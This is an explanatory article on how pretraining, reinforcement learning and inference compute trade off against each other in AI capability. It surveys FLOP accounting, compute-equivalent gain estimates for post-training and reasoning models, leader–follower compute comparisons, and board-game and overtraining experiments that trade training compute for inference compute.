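# Exchange rates between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute in comparisons of AI capability

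## Where the compute goes and what an exchange rate measures

Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform to build and run an AI model. Companies that develop large language models use it in three main ways. They pretrain a model on a very large body of text. They improve it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its high-scoring attempts more likely. They also run the finished model for users, which is called inference. All three can raise a model's score on a hard test, but ten times more of one does not generally raise it as much as ten times more of another. An exchange rate quantifies this difference. It matters most when people compare a leader, the developer or country with more compute, with a follower trying to catch up, because such comparisons usually quote only the ratio of the leader's total compute to the follower's.

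### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining starts from random parameters and runs trillions of tokens through the network. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe this as the most compute-intensive stage of building a model, and note that it reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality or later usefulness. Because of this, nobody has to label or score the text, which makes pretraining easy to scale. But the resulting model continues text instead of answering questions, so developers usually follow pretraining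 with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, which is the same next-token training on curated questions and answers.

In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training material. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout, and the test, program or second model that scores it is a verifier. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess puzzles. A training step begins with 256 puzzles, and the model makes eight attempts at each, for 2,048 rollouts in all. In every rollout it first writes a reasoning trace, here a set of possible continuations of the game, and then plays its moves. The verifier gives 1 if every move matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The software then compares the eight attempts at each puzzle by subtracting their average score from each score and dividing by their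 standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25, and the adjusted score is about +1.7 for each success and about −0.6 for each failure. The update makes the tokens in attempts with positive adjusted scores more likely and those in attempts with negative ones less likely, and the next step starts from the updated model.

The step can also provide no learning signal. Wang and colleagues note that this happens when all attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, because every adjusted score is then zero. Generating the attempts still uses compute, so how much a unit of RL compute improves the model depends on whether the developer has tasks that the current model solves on some attempts but not others.

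Inference generates text as reinforcement learning does, but without the scoring and the update. It belongs in comparisons of capability as well as in accounts of compute use, because a developer can use more of it to get a better answer to a single question, by having the model write a longer reasoning trace or produce many answers from which a verifier picks the best.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $2.7 billion on inference. The R&D figure covers much more than training released models. It also includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and models that the company never releases, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

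### Counting the operations

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when a token passes forward through the network, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

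RL combines the two operations. Shen and colleagues count 10 FLOP per parameter for each token of a rollout: 2 to generate it, 2 to check it against a frozen earlier copy of the model (which keeps the new one from drifting too far), and 6 for the update. Developers who skip the frozen copy use 8.

These rules make it possible to compare pretraining compute with inference compute. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating an answer of 10,000 tokens, including reasoning, takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Three billion such answers use as much compute as the pretraining run.

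The approximations have known gaps. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count. The largest model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 series, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. The rules also leave out the part of the compute per token that grows with the length of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* estimated that this part was typically under 10 percent of the total for the models of its day. It matters more when reasoning traces are long, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of scaling analysis, includes a term for sequence length in its formula. Equal FLOP also don't mean equal chip time. Shen and colleagues count operations instead of running time because running time also reflects engineering factors that differ between pretraining and RL. Comparing two companies' chips can therefore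 give a different ratio from comparing their FLOP.

### Reading a logarithmic chart

Charts of capability usually show compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor, because scores tend to rise by similar amounts with each such multiplication. Suppose a model scores 40 percent with 10²² FLOP of some kind of compute, 50 percent with 10²³ and 60 percent with 10²⁴. On an ordinary axis, the first two points would be squeezed near the left edge. On a logarithmic axis, all three lie on a straight line with a slope of ten percentage points per order of magnitude (factor of ten). The logarithmic axis obscures the fact that the second ten-point gain took ten times as much extra compute as the first.

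No such line can go on forever, because no score can exceed 100 percent. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord assumes that the straight stretches in OpenAI's published charts are the middle of a larger S-curve. Shen and colleagues make the same assumption about their own fits, since following every run to its plateau would have taken far more compute. On a standard S-curve, a model that has achieved nine tenths of the available gain has already slowed to 36 percent of the midpoint rate of improvement.

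The exchange rate depends on the choice of score as much as on the choice of axis. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, while pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Two models can have the same pass@1 and very different pass@k. Suppose one model has a 10 percent chance of solving any problem on a test at each attempt, and another always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10 percent, but with sixteen independent attempts the first solves about 81 percent of the problems and the second still solves 10 percent. In the chess experiments, RL kept raising pass@1, but the pass@16 of the larger models stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell, and further pretraining often improved it more. The same runs would therefore give a different exchange rate for each score. Pass@1 is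 the relevant score for a user who sees one answer, and pass@k suits work in which something can check many candidates and keep a good one.

### The exchange rate

Let a score rise by *a* points for each order of magnitude of compute X, and by *b* points for each order of magnitude of compute Y. One order of magnitude of Y then adds *b* points. Getting the same *b* points from X takes *b*/*a* orders of magnitude, and that ratio is the exchange rate. In terms of factors, multiplying Y by *f* has the same effect as multiplying X by *f* raised to the power *b*/*a*. Ord applies this to pairs of charts with the same vertical axis: he divides the slope of one line by the slope of the other. (A related measure, the compute-equivalent gain, expresses any improvement as the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match it.)

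On a hypothetical science exam, each order of magnitude of pretraining compute adds 12 points and each order of magnitude of RL compute adds 4. An order of magnitude of RL therefore adds as much as a third (4/12) of an order of magnitude of pretraining, so increasing RL compute tenfold raises the score as much as increasing pretraining compute about 2.2 times. Matching a tenfold increase in pretraining compute takes a thousandfold increase in RL compute.

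Increasing RL compute a thousandfold may take less additional compute than increasing pretraining tenfold. If RL began at a thousandth of the pretraining budget, multiplying it by 1,000 brings it level with pretraining and roughly doubles total compute, while multiplying pretraining by ten raises the total nearly tenfold. An exchange rate compares multipliers, but the compute each multiplier adds depends on the starting amount. Ord makes this point about real reasoning models, arguing that scaling RL was worthwhile for their developers because it started from such a small base.

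Some regulations add up the FLOP of all the stages without converting between them. Writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI show in a joint article how badly this can mislead. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, against 48 percent for GPT-4o, the model it is probably based on. The writers guess that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and argue that the same amount of further pretraining would have made almost no difference. This is good evidence against a plain sum, but it does not give an exchange rate for RL, because o1 also writes much longer reasoning traces, so the 29-point gain combines the effects of the extra training and the extra inference.

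### Why the rate is local

An exchange rate compares two slopes at particular points, so it changes wherever either curve bends. It also changes with the task. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, each extra inference token raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more per token, plausibly because it could already handle the problems. The slopes are rough because each model had only three reasoning-effort settings, but a fivefold difference on one benchmark and a reversal on the other are hard to reconcile with a single universal rate.

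The exchange rate also depends on how well the base model was pretrained. In the chess experiments, RL improved models faster when they had seen more pretraining data, and gave limited gains to weakly pretrained ones. A follower with a weak base model may therefore face a worse rate than the leader.

The exchange rate also depends on the method. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues adapted how they used inference compute to the difficulty of each question. In the best case, this matched the performance of ordinary best-of-many sampling with a quarter of the compute. For that purpose, the better method is in effect equivalent to having four times as many chips. Analysts often account for such improvements by multiplying actual compute by an efficiency factor to get "effective compute". Epoch AI cautions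 that a single factor suffices only if the old and new methods give parallel lines when performance is plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. It cites an experiment that compared a modern transformer, the standard design for language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

### Costs paid once and costs paid on every use

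A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for extra inference on every question. Whether it makes sense to trade one for the other therefore depends on how much the developer expects the model to be used.

Snell and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose pretraining a model takes X compute and all its later inference takes Y. A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same data, takes M times as much compute for each, or M(X + Y) in total. A developer who keeps the small model and uses the same total has M(X + Y) − X left for inference, and so can multiply the inference compute on each question by M + (M − 1)X/Y. Under the 6-and-2 approximations, X/Y is three times the ratio of pretraining tokens to tokens served.

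Their larger model had about 14 times the parameters of the small one. Under the formula, the small model can use about 258 times its normal inference compute on each question if the tokens served come to 16 percent of the pretraining tokens, but about 16 times if they outnumber the pretraining tokens 22 to 1. Extra inference generally beat the larger model on the mathematics problems they tested when use was light, but the larger model usually won when use was heavy or on the hardest questions. They conclude that pretraining and inference compute are not "1-to-1 exchangeable".

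Developers can plan for this before training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* calculates the model size that minimizes total training and inference compute, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that the best model size and amount of data also depend on how many repeated attempts the model will make. Recurring costs also change over time, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year. It warns that small distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, may inflate this estimate by doing better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

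### What "ten times the compute" leaves open

On the invented exam, each order of magnitude of pretraining compute adds 12 points and each order of magnitude of RL compute adds 4. The leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. The table shows three ways they might divide their compute between pretraining and RL, assuming that the gains from the two add up and that both sides spend the same inference compute on each question.

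| Leader's units (pretraining / RL / inference) | Follower's units | Pretraining ratio | RL ratio | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 6 / 2 / 2 | 10 | 10 | 16 points |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 8 / 1 / 1 | 2.5 | 20 | 10 points |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 2 / 2 / 6 | 40 | 5 | 22 points |

The total ratio is ten in every row, but the advantage in the largest case is more than twice that in the smallest. The table leaves out spending on experiments and unreleased models. Including it would widen the range of possible splits.

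Inference adds a further ambiguity, because the advantage depends on how many questions each side answers. In the middle row, the leader has 60 times the follower's inference compute. If it also answers 60 times as many questions, each answer gets the same compute as the follower's and the advantage stays at 10 points. If both answer the same number, the leader can use 60 times as much compute on each answer. If inference adds 8 points per order of magnitude of compute, the advantage then rises to 24 points, even though neither side has changed its chips or how it trained its model.

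## Estimates from benchmark curves of what post-training improvements are worth

Developers can improve a pretrained model by fine-tuning it on better examples, training it with RL, teaching it to use a search engine, or having it write several answers and pick one. The compute-equivalent gain measures each of these improvements by the increase in pretraining compute that would help as much, so a gain of 10 matches a tenfold increase. Test scores alone are a poor way to compare the improvements, because ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a test of general knowledge need not be equally large advances.

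### Working backwards from a score

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to express the gain from a post-training improvement as a multiple of training compute. Analysts measure the score of a model trained with compute C, with and without the improvement. They then estimate C′, the compute at which a model without the improvement would reach the higher score. The gain is C′ divided by C. Estimating C′ is the hard part, because usually nobody has trained a model with exactly that much compute. Analysts therefore plot the scores of several models from one family against pretraining compute on a logarithmic axis, fit a straight line or an S-curve, and read off the compute that corresponds to the higher score.

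One of their examples is a verifier for mathematics problems. OpenAI researchers trained it on human judgments of every step in a solution, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, and this added about 8 points to a score of 52 percent. With the ordinary verifier, a model pretrained with about 200 times as much compute scored 72 percent. The extra 2.3 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute therefore added 20 points, or 8.7 points per order of magnitude. At that rate, the 8 points from the better verifier correspond to 8/8.7 = 0.92 orders of magnitude, so the gain is equivalent to using about 8 times as much pretraining compute.

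When there are too few models to draw a curve, a single comparison can give a lower bound on what an improvement is worth. On a set of mathematical word problems, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a verifier to choose among 100 answers beat the 175-billion-parameter version without one. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much compute, so the verifier was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

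### The first survey

Davidson and colleagues applied the procedure to published results on more than a dozen techniques, which they sorted into five classes. The table gives one example from each class.

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | 0.1% | 1 |
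| Prompting | Showing the model examples of step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | A program that has the model try, test and revise its code | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 |
| Choosing solutions | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 |

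Most of the gains in the survey were above 5, and many were above 20. The one-off compute was typically less than 1 percent of pretraining compute. The compute needed for each answer sometimes did not change and sometimes rose about a hundredfold, and it rose even more for the verifier in the table.

These estimates are favorable to the techniques, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and researchers who introduce a technique tend to test it where it does well. When a benchmark offered several valid comparisons, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the one with the highest gain. The gains were also limited to certain tasks. The model that learned to use tools was no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions was equivalent to multiplying its training compute by more than 3,900 when human raters compared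 its responses, which is what the training had optimized, but it brought no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

The survey's appendix shows how much a single estimate can depend on the models and benchmarks used. The figure of about 9 for step-by-step reasoning came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. Scaling up PaLM therefore improved scores less than it should have, which made the prompting look more valuable. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer Anthropic models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. They attribute part of the drop to the new benchmarks, most of which were less mathematical.

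### What the first reasoning models were worth

The most widely used estimate for reasoning models comes from Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT series and used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much. They repeated this for other OpenAI reasoning models and for two mathematics benchmarks, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the second is the first with reasoning training added. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much compute, with a central figure of about 10.

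The gain depended heavily on the task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, it was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Across all the benchmarks on which Epoch AI had scores for such pairs, Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10 percent and more than five percentage points on most of the rest. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken were among the tasks that barely benefited. But most of the benchmarks have short answers that are easy to check, and RL works best on such tasks, so 10 percent probably understates the share of ordinary work that gained nothing.

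Data published a few months later permit a rough check that does not rest on any one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28. It relates this scale to compute using three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which comes in several sizes trained with the same recipe. On average, capability rose by about 0.39 for each order of magnitude of training compute. The gap of 0.51 between GPT-4o and o1 therefore corresponds to 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about 21 times as much training compute. However, the slope differs between Llama generations, and using each one alone gives multipliers from 13 to 70. The estimate of 21 is a little higher than Ho and Berg's central figure and well inside their range. Because it applies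 a slope from Meta's models to OpenAI's, it supports little more than the conclusion that the multiplier is somewhere in the tens.

These numbers measure the gain from a single step, from a model with little or no reasoning training to a model with some, so they are not exchange rates for RL. Ho and Berg think this step probably added less than 20 percent to the compute already used. The gain from the next tenfold increase in RL compute depends on the slope of performance against RL compute, which Ord has tried to estimate from charts that the laboratories published.

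### Better training or longer thinking

Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of the extra training from that of the longer reasoning traces. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with extended thinking on or off. They credited training with the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, and longer reasoning with the further gain from turning thinking on. The two gains were roughly equal. Because gains multiply, splitting a tenfold gain evenly means about 3.2 times from each.

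Even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the share of the improvement credited to training includes some gain from extra thinking. Ho and Berg mention this as a source of uncertainty. Ord corrected for it using the same models and data. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the number of tokens it wrote at each thinking budget, drew a line through the points, and extended it down to the number of tokens Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. The gap between the older model's score and the line at that point is what training added at equal length. The rest of the improvement came from writing more tokens.

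| Benchmark | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking | Training's part of a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% | 1.5 times |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% | 2.4 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% | 1.2 times |

The last column converts Ord's shares into multiples of pretraining compute so that they can be compared with Ho and Berg's estimate. The conversion assumes that the total gain on each benchmark is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of that compute. Under these assumptions, Ord's shares imply that reasoning training alone was worth between 1 and 2.5 times the pretraining compute, compared with Ho and Berg's 3.2 times.

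Ord's comparison is the better of the two because it holds answer length fixed. However, it covers only one pair of models and three benchmarks, and the line has to extend to answers shorter than any Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave. A straight line is also doubtful near the bottom or top of a test's score range, although Ord found that training still contributed less when he allowed for an S-curve. If Anthropic improved the base model between the two releases, the true contribution of reasoning training is smaller still.

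The gains "from longer thinking" also depended on RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have gained those 28 points on MATH simply by writing more. RL taught its successor to make good use of reasoning traces up to 30 times as long, as Ord stresses, so most of the improvement required both the training and the extra tokens. A developer who skipped the training would lose nearly all of the improvement, while one who did the training but kept answers short would keep only the gains in the first column. Ord's split is most useful for telling how much of the improvement requires extra inference compute every time the model is used.

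### How much depends on the slope

A compute-equivalent gain is very sensitive to the slope of the fitted curve. The 29-point difference between GPT-4o and o1 on GPQA Diamond translates to a compute-equivalent gain of only 9x because the curve is steep, at about 30 points per order of magnitude of compute. If the true slope were half that, the same difference would span twice as many orders of magnitude, which would square the gain to 81x.

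The curve may well be too steep. OpenAI's later models had better algorithms and data as well as more pretraining compute, but the fit attributes all of the improvement to compute. Ho and Berg acknowledge that this could make reasoning training look less valuable than it was.

Flat curves inflate the estimated gain. Google researchers fine-tuned PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific papers and had it answer by majority vote. Plain PaLM had improved so slowly with size on the MATH benchmark that a fitted line gave a gain of 1,200,000, which Davidson and colleagues regard as implausible. The method fails when the curve slopes downward. On one algebra benchmark, the larger of two Anthropic models did worse than the smaller, and the formula gave a gain of 0.05 for step-by-step reasoning. That would mean the technique did severe harm, but it raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

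Such dips are common. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models before and after post-training. Among models that were only pretrained, one with more compute often scores below one with less. The best post-trained score at each level of compute rises much more steadily. An analyst could fit the curve to those best scores instead, but they already include the post-training improvements whose worth the method is supposed to estimate.

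Ho and Berg had few models to work with because they could not fit a usable curve for Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models or xAI's Grok, and Google has not disclosed enough for anyone to estimate Gemini's compute. They were also unsure of the pairs they compared, and considered it quite possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. If so, some of the apparent gain from reasoning came from a better base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* states that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, which would remove this problem if true. Contamination is harder to rule out. If test questions have leaked into the training data of some models and not others, the scores partly measure memorization, which can bias the estimates in either direction.

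### Gains that grow with scale, and gains that overlap

When the curves with and without an improvement are not parallel, the definition of its gain is ambiguous. Suppose a plain model gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, an improved model gains 15, and the improved model is 10 points ahead at some level of compute. The plain model needs ten times as much compute to reach the improved model's score, but the improved model can match the plain model's score with about 4.6 times less. Davidson and colleagues point out that either figure could fairly be called the compute-equivalent gain.

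The clearest evidence of curves that are not parallel comes from pretraining. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of small sizes and extended the fitted lines to the much larger compute budgets of real models. Epoch AI cites the widening gap they found between the two designs. They estimate that switching from LSTMs to an early form of the transformer gives a 352-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the later refinements they tested gave about the same gain at every size, and none of those gains was large. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold on a model with 165 million parameters, while the literature credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain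 at large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from new algorithms than small developers have. The direction of this effect is well supported, but its size is not, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the figure of 352 depends on extending the lines across several orders of magnitude. Neither study tested post-training, where the evidence is thinner but mostly points the same way. Step-by-step prompting usually helped larger PaLM models more, and small models struggled to learn to use tools at all. In the Anthropic models, however, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning hardly grew between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, except on the algebra benchmark.

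Gains from different improvements also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested separately, the total gain was a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Davidson and colleagues expect post-training gains to overlap too, but found too few studies reporting both separate and combined results to confirm this. They are probably right, because a model that RL has already taught to reason step by step presumably gains little from a prompt telling it to do so. Multiplying those two gains would count much of the same benefit twice.

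### The models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a compute-equivalent gain for the reasoning training of a 2026 model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's work that runs to September 2026, includes no such estimate more recent than Ho and Berg's article. It does report capability scores, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Converting such a score into a compute-equivalent gain would require the base model's score and compute, and a curve of models without reasoning training that extends to high enough scores. Ho and colleagues note that every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their study in late 2025 was a reasoning model, so that curve has stopped extending to higher scores.

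The calculation can be extended as far as GPT-5, released in August 2025, which scores 2.65 on the published scale. If SemiAnalysis is right that GPT-5 shares GPT-4o's base, everything OpenAI did after pretraining that base, including longer thinking, was worth a factor of about 190 in pretraining compute. The different Llama slopes give factors from 80 to 1,500. Gains this large start to lose their meaning as multiples of pretraining compute. Ho and Berg warn that there may not be enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's, so a very large gain compares a real model with one that might be impossible to build.

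Estimates of yearly progress are more common but combine more sources of improvement. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, post-training included. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10, with a range of 2 to 50. Neither isolates post-training. The main figure for post-training alone is Anthropic's informal estimate of a factor of 3 per year, given without reasoning, and Epoch AI considers the public data on post-training compute too sparse to establish a trend.

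### Whether followers get the same gains

An improvement that benefits both sides equally does not change the ratio of their effective compute. If a leader has ten times a follower's compute and reasoning training multiplies the effective compute of each by 10, the ratio is still ten. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes this point and adds that copying takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and in practice it also has to work out what the leader did. Until the follower finishes, the effective ratio in this example is 100.

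Other developers seem to catch up with the leaders within months rather than years. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) compared successive generations of models on benchmarks chosen for each period. Models with openly downloadable weights, whose developers mostly have less compute than the leaders, took about eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and about five to six months to match the late-2025 models that began the current period of AI agents. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. These figures are an imperfect measure of how fast methods spread, because followers also add compute and train on the leaders' outputs, and because developers can train toward public benchmarks. Even so, they make it hard to argue that the leaders gained a lasting advantage simply by having reasoning training first.

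A follower can adopt the same method as the leader and still gain less from it. If the gain grows with scale, the leader might get a factor of 20 where the follower gets 10, and a compute ratio of 10 becomes an effective ratio of 20. The follower also gains less if it copies the training but lacks the inference compute to run the longer traces. If the leader then gets the full tenfold gain, the follower gets a factor of 3.2 on Ho and Berg's even split, and the effective ratio rises from 10 to about 32. On Ord's figures, the follower gets a factor between 1.2 and 2.4, and the ratio rises to between about 40 and 80.

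## Models and experiments that trade training compute for inference compute

A developer that wants better answers can use more compute to train a model, or use less for training and more each time the model runs. If extra inference compute could always replace training compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute could close the gap by using more inference. Several experiments have measured how much training compute inference can replace, and the cleanest of them uses a board game.

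### Training against search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns entirely from games against itself, to train about 200 agents to play the two-player board game Hex. An AlphaZero agent has a neural network that suggests moves and a tree search that explores how the game might continue. Each position in the tree, called a node, takes one pass through the network. During training, the search finds better moves than the network would find alone, and the network learns from the resulting games. After training, the experimenter can change the inference compute used on each move by making the tree larger or smaller.

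Jones varied the network size, the length of training and the board size, from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents and had them play about 700 million matches. He used the results to calculate Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. He set the top of the scale using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at these board sizes. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time.

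All the agents had trained with trees of 64 nodes. Jones then tested them on the 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes and looked for the combinations of training and search that reached each rating with the least compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed for a given rating by a factor of about 15, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, until the tree was down to a single node.

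This surprised Jones, who had expected a given improvement to take much less inference compute than training compute. It does when compute is counted in operations. A network that can play perfectly on the 9×9 board needs about 500,000 FLOP per pass. Suppose one agent trains with 10¹⁷ FLOP and searches 16 nodes per move, and another trains with 10¹⁶ FLOP and searches 240 nodes per move to play equally well. The second agent uses 9 × 10¹⁶ fewer FLOP in training and about 10⁸ more on each move, so its total compute stays lower until it has played about 800 million moves. Jones attributes the difference to the fact that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all the positions that might come up.

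A game avoids most of the problems that affect estimates from language benchmarks. The winner is clear, perfect play sets the top of the scale, and there are no test questions to leak into the training data. Self-play also supplies as much data as the agent can use, and the experimenter can change the number of nodes without retraining. However, AlphaZero agents are trained entirely by reinforcement learning, starting from random play, so Jones measured an exchange rate between RL and inference compute. Applying that rate to pretraining requires a further assumption.

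### Ways of making the trade in other models

Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI (2023) gathered evidence on several techniques that shift compute between training and inference. Overtraining and pruning reduce the compute needed to run a model but require more compute for training. Repeated sampling and longer reasoning do the opposite.

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than would be best if only training compute mattered. The usual reference point is about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule derived from DeepMind's Chinchilla model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* considers a developer who wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters and expects to process 10 trillion tokens for users. To minimize total compute, the developer should train a model with 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much data as the larger model would use. This takes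 29 percent more compute for training but 55 percent less for each token served, which reduces the total for training and inference by 28 percent.

As the model shrinks further, each additional saving in inference compute requires more training compute. Over the whole range in which overtraining is useful, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that it takes 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute (a factor of 16) to save 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute (a factor of 5). This estimate may be optimistic. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* reports training 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving with more data, but more slowly than scaling laws fitted to ordinary amounts of data would predict.

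Pruning removes parameters from a trained network. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, each round sets the smallest 20 percent of the remaining parameters to zero, resets the rest to their starting values and retrains the network. About ten rounds leave a tenth of the parameters and take 4.5 times the original training compute. The largest image models in the data could shrink this much without losing accuracy. Villalobos and Atkinson suspect that these models were too large for their training data, and do not expect pruning to work as well on harder tasks or on models that generate text.

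In repeated sampling, a model makes as many attempts as the developer chooses, and a verifier or filter picks among them. Villalobos and Atkinson could not fit a curve for longer reasoning, because in 2023 step-by-step reasoning could only be turned on or off.

Their rule of thumb is that each technique can cut training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude while increasing the other by somewhat more than one. Combining techniques could extend the saving to two or three orders of magnitude. In Hex, the savings from overtraining and tree search added up almost fully. Techniques that work in the same way, such as overtraining and pruning, which both make the model smaller, should combine less well. Ord's exchange rate for reinforcement learning builds on this rule of thumb and on Jones's result.

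### Curves of equal capability

On a log-log chart of training compute against inference compute, the combinations that achieve the same score form a curve. The curves that Villalobos and Atkinson fitted are mostly shaped like an L with a sloping corner. They would be straight lines if the exchange rate were constant, for example if one order of magnitude of training compute always replaced 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute. More of one kind of compute makes up for less of the other in the corner, but hardly does along the arms. At one end, inference cannot fall below one attempt or one search node, however well trained the model is. At the other, a weak model gains almost nothing from further attempts once its filter keeps selecting the same wrong answers.

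Villalobos and Atkinson count a stretch of the curve as part of the corner if saving one order of magnitude of one kind of compute requires less than six orders of magnitude more of the other. By this definition, most of the corners are one or two orders of magnitude wide. An exchange rate of 1.5 therefore doesn't predict what happens when a follower has a thousandth of the leader's training compute, which is a gap of three orders of magnitude.

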